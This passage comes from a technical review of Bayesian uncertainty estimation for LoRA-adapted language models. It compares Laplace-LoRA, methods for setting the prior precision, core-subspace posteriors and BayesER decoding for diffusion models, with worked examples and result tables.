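| Cancer, Llama-3 | 3.3 / 0.094 | 2.9 / 0.066 | 2.7 / 0.085 |
| Cancer, BioMedGPT | 2.5 / 0.059 | 2.1 / 0.052 | 3.1 / 0.064 |

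Laplace-LoRA has the lowest ECE in four of the six cases, and the ensemble has the lowest NLL in five. The ensemble's NLL is better partly because it answered more questions correctly. On metabolic disorders with BioMedGPT, for example, its accuracy was 87.1%, compared with 83.3% for Laplace-LoRA. On cancer, all three methods were at least 96% accurate and the test set had only about 370 questions, so the differences mean little. Laplace-LoRA did much worse relative to an ensemble of three here than on Llama 2, where its NLL was lower than the ensemble's on five tasks and equal on BoolQ. The single adapters here were also much less overconfident to begin with, after only four passes through the training data.

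The table probably does not show the effect of the Laplace step alone. In a two-way choice, averaging over a Gaussian logit cannot change the answer, apart from sampling noise. Yet with Llama-3 on metabolic disorders, the single adapter was 85.8% accurate and Laplace-LoRA was 83.4% accurate, a difference of about 50 test questions. On neurodegenerative diseases, the single adapter correctly rejected 97% of non-interacting pairs, while Laplace-LoRA rejected 85%. Differences this large suggest that the two methods started from different fine-tuned checkpoints. Jantre and colleagues also did not test temperature scaling, which might have improved the single adapters' calibration by as much.

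## Choosing the prior precision

Jantre and colleagues fixed λ at 0.1 for their protein models, while Yang and colleagues fitted it to data. The choice matters because this one number largely determines how uncertain the model is. In a direction where the training data contribute curvature h, the posterior variance is 1/(h + λ):

| Curvature h | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
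| 1 | 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.0099 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0091 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Changing the prior precision λ has almost no effect on the posterior variance in directions where the curvature h is much larger than λ. But most directions in an adapter posterior are nearly flat, and their variance is close to 1/λ.

Suppose a two-way question has a logit of 3, and the squared derivatives of that logit in flat directions add up to 10. The logit's variance is then about 10/λ. The probit formula changes the checkpoint's probability of 0.953 to 0.95 with λ = 100, 0.93 with λ = 10, 0.79 with λ = 1 and 0.62 with λ = 0.1.

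Real adapters behave in much the same way. In *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large and compared values of λ up to 30 times apart on the same checkpoints. The average logit variance multiplied by λ agreed to within 10% across these values, so nearly all of the variance was inversely proportional to λ.

Fitting λ to the training data is called empirical Bayes. A prior should be independent of the training data, but fitting a single number carries little risk of overfitting unless the data set is tiny.

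### Maximising the marginal likelihood

The marginal likelihood is the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior. A good λ makes the labels probable before the model has seen them. Under the Laplace approximation, its logarithm is

log p(D | λ) ≈ log p(D | θ_MAP) − (λ/2)‖θ_MAP‖² + (P/2) log λ − ½ log det(H + λI)

where P is the number of weights. The first term measures how well the checkpoint fits the data, and it stays constant when the checkpoint is fixed. The second penalises a prior too narrow for weights as large as the trained ones, so it favours a small λ. The last two terms combine into

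−½ Σᵢ log(1 + hᵢ/λ)

where the hᵢ are the eigenvalues of H. This sum penalises a prior much wider than the posterior, because such a prior spreads its probability over many settings of the weights that the data rule out. It favours a large λ.

The two pressures balance when

λ‖θ_MAP‖² = Σᵢ hᵢ/(hᵢ + λ)

Each term on the right is close to 1 in directions that the data determine well and close to 0 in flat directions, so the sum is the effective number of weights that the data determine. If the data determined all P weights, the prior variance 1/λ would equal the average squared weight.

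This calculation needs no held-out labels and extends easily to a separate λ for each layer. Separate values for A and B would also help when an adapter's two matrices differ greatly in scale. If A becomes ten times larger and B ten times smaller, the balance condition adjusts each λ to keep the logit variances the same.

The formula assumes that the checkpoint minimises the loss for the λ under consideration. MacKay met this condition by retraining the network after each update of λ until the weights and λ converged. Repeated retraining now takes too much compute, so most software updates λ around a fixed checkpoint. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (Antorán et al.) shows that the estimate can then deteriorate badly.

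The problem already appears with one weight. Suppose training without weight decay has left it at 0.5, the minimum of a quadratic loss with curvature h. The table compares the λ from the formula above with the λ we get by also moving the weight to its proper MAP value, 0.5 × h/(h + λ):

| Curvature h | λ, weight fixed at 0.5 | Resulting variance | λ, weight moved to its MAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
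| 100 | 3.9 | 0.0096 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.39 | no finite maximum |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 4.9 | no finite maximum |

When h = 100, the data constrain the weight to be near 0.5, and the corrected and uncorrected calculations agree. When h = 0.01, the data barely distinguish 0.5 from zero, so the corrected calculation favours a prior concentrated at zero. The uncorrected calculation still counts 0.5 as evidence that weights are large, and gives a very wide posterior. The results should be less extreme in a real adapter because many weights share one λ.

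Antorán and colleagues apply this correction to whole networks. They keep the Jacobian and the curvature from the checkpoint, find the weights that minimise the loss of the linearised model, and use the norm of those weights in the formula. Minimising that loss is a convex problem and does not involve retraining the network. On a toy regression task with a network of 2,600 weights, the uncorrected λ gave error bars wider than the spread of the targets, and the correction fixed this.

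Another solution is to update λ throughout training, so that the weights and λ converge together. *Online Laplace Model Selection Revisited* (Lin, Antorán and Hernández-Lobato, 2023) proved that the uncorrected formula gives a lower bound on the marginal likelihood of the linearised model, and that the bound is exact once both have converged. In tests on five small regression data sets, using networks with 50 hidden units, updating λ during training consistently gave the best or nearly the best test likelihood, while fitting it afterwards was competitive on only one data set. However, this method can't start from a finished checkpoint, such as a model that someone else has already fine-tuned.

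Researchers also disagree about how well the marginal likelihood predicts performance on new data. *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (2021) found that models with a higher marginal likelihood tended to have higher test accuracy. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) repeats the objection of Lotfi and colleagues (2022) that the Laplace version uses only one of the loss's many minima. It also lists sensitivity to the prior variance as a weakness. This sensitivity is a reason for caution when comparing architectures, but it also makes the formula usable for choosing λ.

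### Tuning on held-out questions

The alternative is to choose the λ that gives the lowest NLL on held-out labelled questions. The standard method is grid search. Yang and colleagues used gradient descent instead, which is possible because their sampled logits vary smoothly with λ when the random noise is fixed.

Validation tuning directly optimises prediction quality and does not require the checkpoint to be a minimum. It can also compensate for other errors in the posterior, as it did for last-layer Laplace on Llama 2.

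The main drawback of choosing λ on held-out data is that it leaves fewer examples for training. Setting aside 20% of 64 examples also gives only 13 for validation, too few to choose λ reliably. The held-out questions usually come from the same source as the training questions, so a λ that suits them may be wrong for unfamiliar ones.

### Estimating λ before fine-tuning

Kuśmierczyk and colleagues estimate λ from the pretrained model and the labelled training set, before fine-tuning. They ask how large a random adapter would have to be to explain the pretrained model's errors on the new task.

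Suppose every entry of A and B comes from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so that λ = 1/σ². Each entry of BA is a sum of r products, where r is the rank. Each product has variance σ² × σ² = σ⁴, and the products are independent, so the entry has variance

rσ⁴

With r = 8 and σ = 0.1, this variance is 0.0008. A rank-16 adapter with a σ about 16% smaller has the same variance and approximately the same effect on the model's outputs.

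Estimating this variance is difficult because the task provides only one adapter, not a sample of many. But every training example shares that adapter, and this makes their errors correlated. Take a yes/no task and let eₙ be the label (1 or 0) minus the pretrained model's probability of "yes" on example n. Let gₙ be the gradient of that probability with respect to the full weight matrix. An update with entries of variance τ shifts the probabilities on examples n and m with a covariance of about τ(gₙ · gₘ). Noise in the labels is independent between examples, so it does not affect the expected product of the two errors:

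E[eₙeₘ] ≈ τ(gₙ · gₘ), for n ≠ m

If the pretrained model makes errors in the same direction on examples with similar gradients, one change to the weights could correct them together, which points to a large τ. If the errors on similar examples are unrelated, they look like label noise. Fitting τ to all the pairs by least squares gives

τ̂ = Σ eₙeₘ(gₙ · gₘ) / Σ (gₙ · gₘ)²

with both sums over pairs of different examples. For instance, if two examples have errors of 0.5 each and gₙ · gₘ = 5, that pair alone suggests τ = 0.25/5 = 0.05. If one error is −0.5, it suggests −0.05, so the estimate needs many pairs to be useful. When the overall estimate is zero or negative, the algorithm sets λ to its maximum.

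LoRA software usually multiplies BA by a constant α/r, which makes the variance of each entry τ = α²σ⁴/r. Solving for the precision gives

λ̂ = α/√(τ̂r)

For a fixed α, λ should fall as r^(−1/2), so quadrupling the rank r should halve it. The estimate takes one forward and backward pass over the training set. On RoBERTa-large it took at most 40 seconds, compared with 30 to 40 minutes for fine-tuning.

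Kuśmierczyk and colleagues first checked the method on toy data, where they knew the true σ. The average estimate was within 4% of it for regression and 6% for classification, but the classification tasks had 400,000 examples each, and the test covered only small updates. In another toy network, the approximation was accurate as long as the average prior variance of the output was below about 0.003, which for a probability means a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points. With stronger priors, the method overestimates λ. Fine-tuning often moves probabilities by much more than 5.5 points. On AG News, where the task is to sort news articles into four topics, it raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy from 70% to as much as 92%.

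### Results on RoBERTa-large

The language-model experiments used AG News and three review-sentiment datasets (SST-2, MR and CR), with 64 to 4,096 labelled examples. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues kept 20% for validation and trained every model on the rest for 10,000 steps of 32 examples, without weight decay. This meant more than 6,000 passes through the smallest training sets and about 100 through the largest. All the Laplace methods used the same checkpoint and K-FAC factors, and differed only in λ.

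The table averages their results over the four tasks. Each cell shows the NLL followed by the ECE in percentage points:

| Method | 64 examples | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain checkpoint | 0.81 / 9.3 | 0.72 / 8.0 | 0.65 / 7.1 | 0.47 / 6.0 |
| Marginal likelihood | 0.81 / 30.6 | 0.73 / 33.3 | 0.61 / 33.3 | 0.28 / 11.6 |
| Prior predictive matching | 0.40 / 4.5 | 0.36 / 4.2 | 0.29 / 3.6 | 0.24 / 2.7 |
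| λ tuned on validation data | 0.36 / 6.0 | 0.27 / 3.6 | 0.23 / 2.7 | 0.21 / 2.1 |
| Plain checkpoint with temperature scaling | 0.63 / 6.1 | 0.27 / 3.2 | 0.24 / 1.9 | 0.21 / 1.5 |

Prior predictive matching gave a lower NLL than the plain checkpoint in all 46 runs, and than the marginal likelihood in all 35 runs with up to 1,024 examples. With 4,096 examples, the marginal likelihood did better on MR (0.284 against 0.296) and SST-2 (0.160 against 0.203). On MR with 64 examples, the pretrained model without fine-tuning had an NLL of 0.461, slightly better than the 0.477 from prior predictive matching.

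Tuning λ on validation data gave a lower average NLL at every size. With 256 or more examples, temperature scaling of the plain checkpoint did about as well without any posterior. Prior predictive matching is therefore most useful when labels are too scarce to set some aside for validation. This comparison somewhat understates the method's value, because a user who didn't need validation data could have trained on all the examples.

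Choosing λ by marginal likelihood failed as the one-weight example suggests. It gave values orders of magnitude below those from prior predictive matching, which made the posterior so wide that the models became severely underconfident. On AG News with 64 examples, accuracy fell from 85.5% to 39.8% because the variance was much larger than the differences between the logits.

A further experiment supports this explanation. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues fine-tuned the models again with a weight penalty of strength λ̂, so that each checkpoint was closer to a true MAP estimate. Maximising the marginal likelihood then gave a λ close to λ̂, and the two methods had similar NLL and calibration. The penalty lowered accuracy on the smallest training sets, where it kept the adapters close to the pretrained model.

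Yang and colleagues also trained without weight decay, yet the marginal likelihood worked well on most of their Llama 2 tasks. They made far fewer passes through the data, which may have left more curvature. Their Mistral model's underconfidence on ARC-Easy could be a milder case of the same failure.

The predicted scaling with rank did not hold for the λ that gave the best predictions. On AG News and CR with 1,024 examples, Kuśmierczyk and colleagues varied the rank from 4 to 64 and found the λ with the lowest validation NLL:

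| Task and rank | Best λ | Estimated λ̂ | Test NLL at best λ | Test NLL at λ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 4 | 2,512 | 3,340 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| AG News, 16 | 631 | 1,670 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AG News, 64 | 158 | 835 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| CR, 4 | 631 | 988 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| CR, 16 | 158 | 494 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| CR, 64 | 63 | 247 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

The best λ fell roughly as 1/r rather than r^(−1/2), so the estimate became worse as the rank grew. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues trace the difference to the linearised predictive. Under the prior, A and B are both random, and the variance of their product is proportional to 1/λ². The linearised predictive varies one matrix at a time while the other keeps its trained value, so its variance is proportional to 1/λ. With the factors of r included, this variance is about α²/(rλ), so λ must fall as 1/r to keep it constant. The r^(−1/2) rule is correct for the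 prior, but users of Laplace-LoRA need a λ for the linearised predictive. Fitting a temperature removed the loss at every rank, but it still requires validation data.

Kuśmierczyk and colleagues also used the mutual information between the answer and the weights to detect inputs from a different task. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen foreign input has higher mutual information than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. With news articles as the foreign inputs for the three review tasks, prior predictive matching had an average AUROC of 0.79 to 0.81, depending on the amount of training data. It beat validation tuning in 30 of 34 runs and the marginal likelihood in all 34.

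With film reviews as the foreign inputs for AG News, validation tuning did slightly better, by 0.01 to 0.02. The marginal likelihood was worse than guessing with 64 examples (0.36) but the best method with 4,096, at 0.95 against 0.90 for prior predictive matching. The comparison leaves out the plain checkpoint because it has no mutual information, but the checkpoint's highest answer probability would have been a natural baseline for judging whether the posterior was needed.

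### Carrying λ from a narrow network to a wide one

Searching for λ means evaluating the posterior at many values, which can be slow for a large model. *σTransfer* (Bergna, Ruiz Mazo et al., 2026) searches on a narrow network and reuses the result on a wide one.

This does not work with the usual prior, as the output layer shows. A logit is a weighted sum of d features, where d is the width. If the squared features average 1, the prior variance of the logit is d/λ. Increasing the width from 128 to 2,048 raises this variance 16-fold, so λ would have to be 16 times larger to compensate. σTransfer gives each output weight a precision of λd instead of λ, which makes the prior variance of the logit 1/λ at both widths. Other layers have their own scaling factors. The method also relies on the maximal update parametrisation (μP), which scales initial weights and learning rates so that training behaves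 similarly at every width. Bergna and colleagues proved that the prior variances converge as the width grows in simple feed-forward networks, but they did not prove this for transformers.

They measure the difference between the λ values chosen on the narrow and wide networks in bits, where one bit is a factor of two. Their first tests used small networks. On three sets of molecular measurements, with widths of 512 and 4,096, the average difference was 0.4 to 0.9 bits with σTransfer and 1.5 to 5.0 bits with standard training and the usual prior. On MNIST, with widths of 128 and 4,096, the search for λ took 1.5 seconds on the narrow network and 7,560 seconds on the wide one. Using the narrow network's λ raised the wide network's test NLL by 0.002.

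For language models, Bergna and colleagues trained small GPT-style transformers on a billion tokens, froze them, and fitted a linear classifier to their final features for each of ten text-classification tasks. The posterior covered only this classifier, so the results don't show whether σTransfer would work for LoRA adapters. They also tested public models with about one billion and seven billion parameters:

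| Transfer | Difference in λ, σTransfer | Difference in λ, usual prior | Increase in NLL, σTransfer | Increase in NLL, usual prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 128 to 2,048 | 0.65 bits | 2.65 bits | 0.0014 | 0.0132 |
| 1 billion to 7 billion parameters | 0.15 bits | 0.70 bits | under 0.0001 | 0.0036 |

Even the usual prior did only slightly worse in these tests. The public models are an easy case because the larger is only twice as wide as the smaller (4,096 versus 2,048), so the output-layer argument predicts a shift of one bit. The time saved was also small on most tasks. On AG News, the search took 4 seconds on the smaller public model and 9 on the larger. The saving was large only for tasks with many answer categories, such as DBpedia, where the search took 40 seconds instead of 3.7 hours.

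In the language-model tests, Bergna and colleagues chose λ by maximising the marginal likelihood around a fixed classifier, even though the best weights shift with λ, a problem that Antorán and colleagues had identified. When they corrected for this shift, σTransfer lost its advantage on the public models. On the eight tasks they rechecked, the average difference was 0.56 bits with either method. On MNIST, the λ that maximised the wide network's uncorrected marginal likelihood did not give the best test NLL, and a λ carried over from the narrow network sometimes did better. They therefore used validation NLL as the main criterion in their image experiments.

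## Uncertainty over a smaller core of weights and over an unmodified checkpoint

Laplace-LoRA treats every adapter weight as uncertain and centres its posterior on a fine-tuned checkpoint. Two methods from 2026 keep the Kronecker-factored curvature but place the uncertainty differently. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (Dubovik, Marszałek et al., 2026) limits the uncertainty to a small matrix inside each adapter. BayesER, from *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models*, places it around a released checkpoint without fine-tuning.

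Making only some of the weights uncertain is an older idea. *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference* (2020) proposed training a network as usual, then computing a posterior over a small subset of its weights and keeping the rest fixed.

### A small matrix between two frozen ones

Dubovik and colleagues write the weight update as ARB. The input passes through A, which reduces it to r numbers, then through the r by r core R, and then through B, which expands the result to full width. They treat the input as a row vector, so the matrices appear in the opposite order to LoRA's BA. A and B come from the singular value decomposition of the pretrained matrix W₀ and contain its r strongest input and output directions. In the basic version, fine-tuning changes only R.

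For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8, ordinary LoRA trains 65,536 weights, while the core has 64, which is 1,024 times fewer. At rank r the ratio is 8,192/r, so it falls to 128 at rank 64. Dubovik and colleagues give up part of this reduction to use higher ranks and adapt more matrices. Their rank-64 version of Llama 2 7B has 0.9 million core weights, which implies about 220 adapted matrices.

The core also makes it unnecessary to truncate the Kronecker factors as Laplace-LoRA does. It takes in r numbers and puts out r numbers, so both of its factors are r by r. At rank 8 they have 128 entries between them. For the 64 query and value matrices of Llama 2 7B that makes 8,192 numbers, compared with 5.6 million for Laplace-LoRA. (Dubovik and colleagues write that storage for full factors grows as r⁴, but that is the size of the full covariance of one core. Their own parameter counts match 2r².)

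At rank 8, one could even do without K-FAC. The 64 cores have 4,096 weights in total, so the complete GGN, with every correlation within and between layers, would take 67 megabytes. At rank 64, with 0.9 million weights, it would take more than three terabytes.

Freezing A and B removes the redundant directions that cause problems in ordinary LoRA, because two different cores never produce the same update if A and B have full rank. But the choice of A affects the prior. A includes the singular values of W₀, so a direction with a singular value of 10 gets ten times the prior standard deviation of a direction with a singular value of 1. The same λ therefore allows larger changes in directions where W₀ has larger singular values.

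To model correlations between layers, Dubovik and colleagues stack the Kronecker factors of all the layers and fit one shared low-rank basis to the stack. This seems unlikely to recover the correlations, because each factor averages products of activations, or of gradients, from a single layer, while a correlation between layers depends on products of quantities from both. Suppose two layers have one weight each, and both weights have gradients of 1 and −1 on two examples. Their correlation is 1. If the second weight's gradients are −1 and 1 instead, the correlation is −1, but the average squared gradient in each layer is still 1. A shared basis can impose a common structure on the layers, but the stored factors don't contain the information needed to check whether that structure is right. The experiments do not test the shared basis separately.

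### Accuracy and calibration with a core posterior

Dubovik and colleagues compared the Laplace approximation with SWAG, a sampling-based method that continues training after convergence and estimates the covariance from the spread of the weights it visits. An earlier version of the work, *Minimal Ranks, Maximum Confidence* (Marszałek, Bałazy and colleagues, 2025), used only SWAG. The table shows results for RoBERTa-large on CoLA, RTE, SST-2 and MRPC, a paraphrase-recognition task. Each cell gives accuracy (%), ECE (percentage points) and NLL. The LoRA adapters have rank 8 and the cores rank 16.

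| Task | LoRA | LoRA with SWAG | Core, no posterior | Core with SWAG | Core with K-FAC Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 87.0 / 12.5 / 0.93 | 87.4 / 3.7 / 0.35 | 85.9 / 9.6 / 0.52 | 86.3 / 4.6 / 0.37 | 85.1 / 4.0 / 0.37 |
| MRPC | 91.2 / 8.6 / 0.73 | 91.2 / 4.8 / 0.32 | 90.4 / 7.9 / 0.45 | 90.9 / 4.7 / 0.30 | 90.7 / 4.7 / 0.26 |
| RTE | 87.4 / 12.5 / 1.07 | 87.7 / 7.8 / 0.39 | 88.4 / 9.7 / 0.64 | 88.8 / 7.3 / 0.45 | 88.8 / 5.9 / 0.30 |
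| SST-2 | 96.2 / 3.2 / 0.20 | 96.6 / 3.0 / 0.14 | 95.9 / 3.2 / 0.16 | 95.8 / 2.5 / 0.15 | 95.6 / 1.4 / 0.13 |

The core with a Laplace posterior has the lowest NLL on three of the four tasks, and its accuracy is clearly lower than LoRA's only on CoLA. Very small cores do much worse. At rank 2, the core has 384 weights across the whole model, and its accuracy on RTE is 62%, compared with 87% for rank-2 LoRA.

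On Llama 2 7B, Dubovik and colleagues also tried training A and B together with R and then freezing them for the posterior. They took the Laplace-LoRA results from Yang and colleagues. The cells again show accuracy, ECE and NLL:

| Method | Numbers stored for the posterior | OpenBookQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace-LoRA, rank 8 | 5.6 million | 78.9 / 6.4 / 0.65 | 85.1 / 5.4 / 0.49 | 65.3 / 7.4 / 0.88 |
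| Trained A and B, rank 8, four matrices per layer | 16,000 | 80.6 / 6.5 / 0.60 | 85.9 / 4.6 / 0.46 | 68.8 / 6.4 / 0.88 |
| Trained A and B, rank 8, query and value only | 8,100 | 78.8 / 10.1 / 0.77 | 84.5 / 4.6 / 0.49 | 65.4 / 10.0 / 0.99 |
| Frozen A and B, rank 100 | 4.5 million | 80.2 / 10.7 / 0.63 | 84.0 / 7.9 / 0.51 | 63.1 / 9.6 / 0.98 |
| Frozen A and B, rank 64 | 1.8 million | 78.0 / 9.2 / 0.66 | 82.7 / 8.5 / 0.53 | 61.0 / 7.9 / 0.97 |
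| Frozen A and B, rank 32 | 0.4 million | 75.4 / 6.0 / 0.67 | 82.7 / 6.6 / 0.52 | 53.6 / 6.0 / 1.09 |
| Frozen A and B, rank 64, SWAG | 6.4 million | 78.6 / 10.7 / 0.74 | 83.4 / 5.1 / 0.60 | 62.3 / 20.5 / 1.46 |

The largest loss of accuracy is on ARC-Challenge, where the rank-32 core answers 53.6% of the questions correctly and Laplace-LoRA answers 65.3%. The rank-32 checkpoint scored only 52.2% without the posterior, so the loss comes from fine-tuning, which cannot learn the task as well with A and B frozen. The rank-32 core's confidence matches its modest accuracy, which gives it the lowest ECE on ARC-Challenge but a poor NLL.

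The 16,000-number posterior looks better than Laplace-LoRA at a tiny fraction of the size, but it started from a better checkpoint. Before any Laplace step, Dubovik and colleagues' checkpoint had an NLL of 1.87 on ARC-Challenge, against 3.28 for Yang and colleagues'. Dubovik and colleagues used weight decay, stopped training early, and adapted more matrices.

The version restricted to the query and value matrices makes a fairer comparison. On OpenBookQA, its posterior reduced the ECE from 16.5 points to 10.1, while Laplace-LoRA reduced it from 16.1 to 6.4. On ARC-Challenge, the smaller posterior reduced it from 21.9 to 10.0, and Laplace-LoRA from 31.0 to 7.4. On ARC-Easy, the smaller posterior did slightly better. So 4,096 uncertain weights, 0.1% of those trained, can correct much of the overconfidence. Dubovik and colleagues did not test temperature scaling, which fits a single parameter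 and might have done as well.

Replacing Kronecker factors with a diagonal hardly changed the NLL on RoBERTa, but it sometimes mattered more on Llama 2. For example, on ARC-Easy at rank 64, the diagonal version had an ECE of 13.3 points and the Kronecker version 7.4.

The choice of directions made a far larger difference. On the same task and at the same rank, accuracy was 82.0% with the strongest directions of W₀ and 40.4% with random ones. Choosing directions based on the training inputs as well as W₀ raised it to 83.4%. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) similarly found that choosing a good subspace for the posterior often helps more than enlarging the subspace.

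### How a diffusion language model fills in an answer

Most language models write from left to right. A masked diffusion model, such as Dream or LLaDA, starts with an answer made up entirely of mask tokens. In each pass, it predicts a probability distribution for every masked position, using the tokens already present on either side. A decoding rule picks which predictions to keep, and the model runs again with those tokens in place. The usual rule keeps every position where the top token's probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.9, or the most confident position if none does. The model does not revise a token it has kept, so an early mistake becomes part of the context for the rest of the answer.

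BayesER draws ten sets of weights from a Laplace posterior and averages their predictions at each masked position. It uses the average to choose which token to write and to count how many positions pass the threshold. It then fills that many positions, starting with those where the averaged distribution has the lowest entropy.

Suppose the checkpoint gives its top token a probability of 0.95 at one position and 0.92 at another. With a threshold of 0.9, the usual rule fills both. Suppose also that two sampled models give that token 0.99 and 0.75 at the first position, and 0.93 and 0.91 at the second. The averages are 0.87 and 0.92, so BayesER fills only the second position. It leaves the first for another pass, in which the model can condition on the new token.

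Mutual information works less well for this purpose because it is zero wherever the sampled models agree, even if they are all unsure and the position still needs more context. On 128 programming problems from the MBPP benchmark, with one uncertain layer and λ = 200, ordering by mutual information gave 48% accuracy, compared with 57% for BayesER. With λ = 2,000, the two were equally accurate.

### A posterior with no fine-tuning behind it

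BayesER attaches rank-8 adapters to the query and value matrices of the last one to four layers and never trains them. The adapter matrix B starts at zero, as usual in LoRA, so the posterior is centred exactly on the released checkpoint.

As long as B is zero, changing A has no effect on the output, so the curvature for A is zero and its posterior is the same as its prior. In a linearised model, the uncertainty in A would not affect the output either. But BayesER runs the original network with sampled weights, so the noise in A affects the output whenever the sampled B is not zero. With λ = 200, that noise has a standard deviation of 0.07. The usual LoRA initialisation gives the entries of A a standard deviation of roughly 0.01 in a model of Dream's width, so each sampled A is mostly noise that no data have constrained. The curvature for B is computed at the original, much smaller A, so it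 understates the effect of changing B when A is sampled.

The data are partly masked sequences for the task at hand, usually from its training set. As in Laplace-LoRA, the labels come from the model's own predictions. The curvature calculation uses neither the correct tokens at the masked positions nor the pretraining data.

Sampling weights works here only if λ is large enough to keep the samples close to the checkpoint. With four uncertain layers, accuracy on the 128 MBPP problems was 59% at λ = 500, 46% at λ = 200 and 0% at λ = 100. The number of passes per answer rose from 46 to 224 because few positions reached the threshold.

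### Results and costs of reordering

The main experiments used Dream 7B. MBPP and HumanEval contain programming problems, GSM8K and MATH500 mathematics problems, and Countdown asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number. The confidence in an answer is the geometric mean of its token probabilities at the moment the decoder kept them. The table shows accuracy and ECE for the threshold rule, for ordering by the checkpoint's own entropy, and for two settings of BayesER:

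| Task | Threshold | Checkpoint entropy | BayesER, tuned for accuracy | BayesER, tuned for calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 57.6 / 29.2 | 57.0 / 29.0 | 57.5 / 23.5 | 56.7 / 16.3 |
| HumanEval | 54.9 / 30.9 | 57.3 / 27.3 | 56.3 / 24.8 | 55.1 / 20.2 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 / 10.0 | 78.2 / 7.1 | 78.0 / 7.2 | 76.9 / 6.5 |
| MATH500 | 42.4 / 45.5 | 40.0 / 46.3 | 43.5 / 42.7 | same setting |
| Sudoku (4 by 4) | 97.6 / 3.1 | 97.6 / 3.0 | 97.5 / 4.0 | 97.4 / 3.0 |
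| Countdown | 18.9 / 66.5 | 23.9 / 60.1 | 32.1 / 29.0 | 27.8 / 25.7 |

BayesER improved calibration most on MBPP, HumanEval and Countdown, even though it reused the MBPP posterior for HumanEval. On GSM8K, ordering by the checkpoint's entropy improved calibration nearly as much as BayesER did, without needing a posterior. On Countdown, another method that looks ahead at possible next steps was more accurate, at 41.5%, but had an ECE of 45.6 points.

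The advantage mostly disappeared on LLaDA 8B. BayesER's accuracy and ECE were within one point of those from checkpoint entropy on MBPP, HumanEval and GSM8K. It was less accurate than the threshold rule on MATH500 (35.4% against 38.0%) and Countdown (28.8% against 35.1%), and worse calibrated on MATH500. The number of uncertain layers, the threshold and λ also differed between tasks, and BayesER seems to have benefited from having many settings to choose from, which the simpler rules did not.

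The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Unlike the ECE, it reflects how well the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. On MBPP, the calibration setting reduced the Brier score from 0.319 to 0.256, but giving every answer a confidence of 0.567, the overall accuracy, would have produced a better score of 0.245.

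In *Unsure but Certain*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026) found the same weakness in LLaDA's ordinary confidence scores. When they swapped characters in GSM8K questions, accuracy fell from 56% to 37%, but average confidence fell only from 0.988 to 0.982. The AUROC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones was 0.575, barely above guessing. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 61 points to 13 but left the AUROC unchanged. The BayesER experiments include neither temperature scaling nor a measure of ranking, so they don't show whether the posterior does more than lower the model's confidence.

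The extra computation is moderate if few layers are uncertain, because the ten samples share the activations of the earlier layers. On HumanEval, the threshold rule took 13.4 minutes, compared with 17 to 22 minutes for BayesER with one uncertain layer and 29 to 53 minutes with four. Peak memory rose from 14.4 to at most 15.7 gibibytes.

### Which weights should carry the uncertainty

A posterior over the core can represent uncertainty about how strongly an adapter should connect its chosen input and output directions, but not about whether those are the right directions. Raha, Khare and Patra (2026) proved in *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* that, on average over inputs, a Laplace posterior over a subset of weights can only underestimate the predictive variance of the linearised posterior over all of them, and that adding weights to the subset never widens the gap.

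In the earlier two-weight example with K = (3, 4) and λ = 1, the logits with gradients (3, 4) and (4, −3) had variances of 0.96 and 25 when both weights were uncertain. If only the first weight is uncertain, its precision is 3² + 1 = 10 and the variances become 0.9 and 1.6. The logit that the data constrain keeps nearly all of its variance, while the other loses most of it. Lowering λ cannot restore the lost variance, since even at λ = 0 the second variance would be only 16/9, or about 1.8.

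However, the full Laplace posterior is itself an approximation, and matching it need not give the best predictions. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) compared networks with some or all of their weights uncertain under four inference methods. Usually, at least one partly uncertain network predicted better than the fully uncertain one. Yang and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since leaving a quarter of Llama 2's layers out of the Laplace approximation did no harm.

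Uncertainty about a small fine-tuning update may not capture uncertainty about what the model learned in pretraining. Suppose a model fine-tuned on science questions is asked for the birth year of a minor poet who never appeared in its pretraining data. Separately pretrained models might each give a different year, but samples from an adapter posterior share the same frozen weights and may well all give the same wrong year.

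Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, make this argument measurable. They compare the average loss of several models with the loss of their pooled prediction. The difference is the part of the error that disagreement can reveal. If two models both give the correct token a probability of 0.1, pooling them does not reduce the loss, so disagreement reveals none of the error. In their experiments with small character-level models, the part that disagreement reveals shrank predictably as the models shared more of their training before separating. They conclude that methods which explore the surroundings of a single trained solution miss much of the uncertainty. Laplace-LoRA is one of these methods, though they did not test it. *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022) had already noted that repeatedly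 fine-tuning one pretrained model tends to produce similar models and only marginal gains from averaging them.

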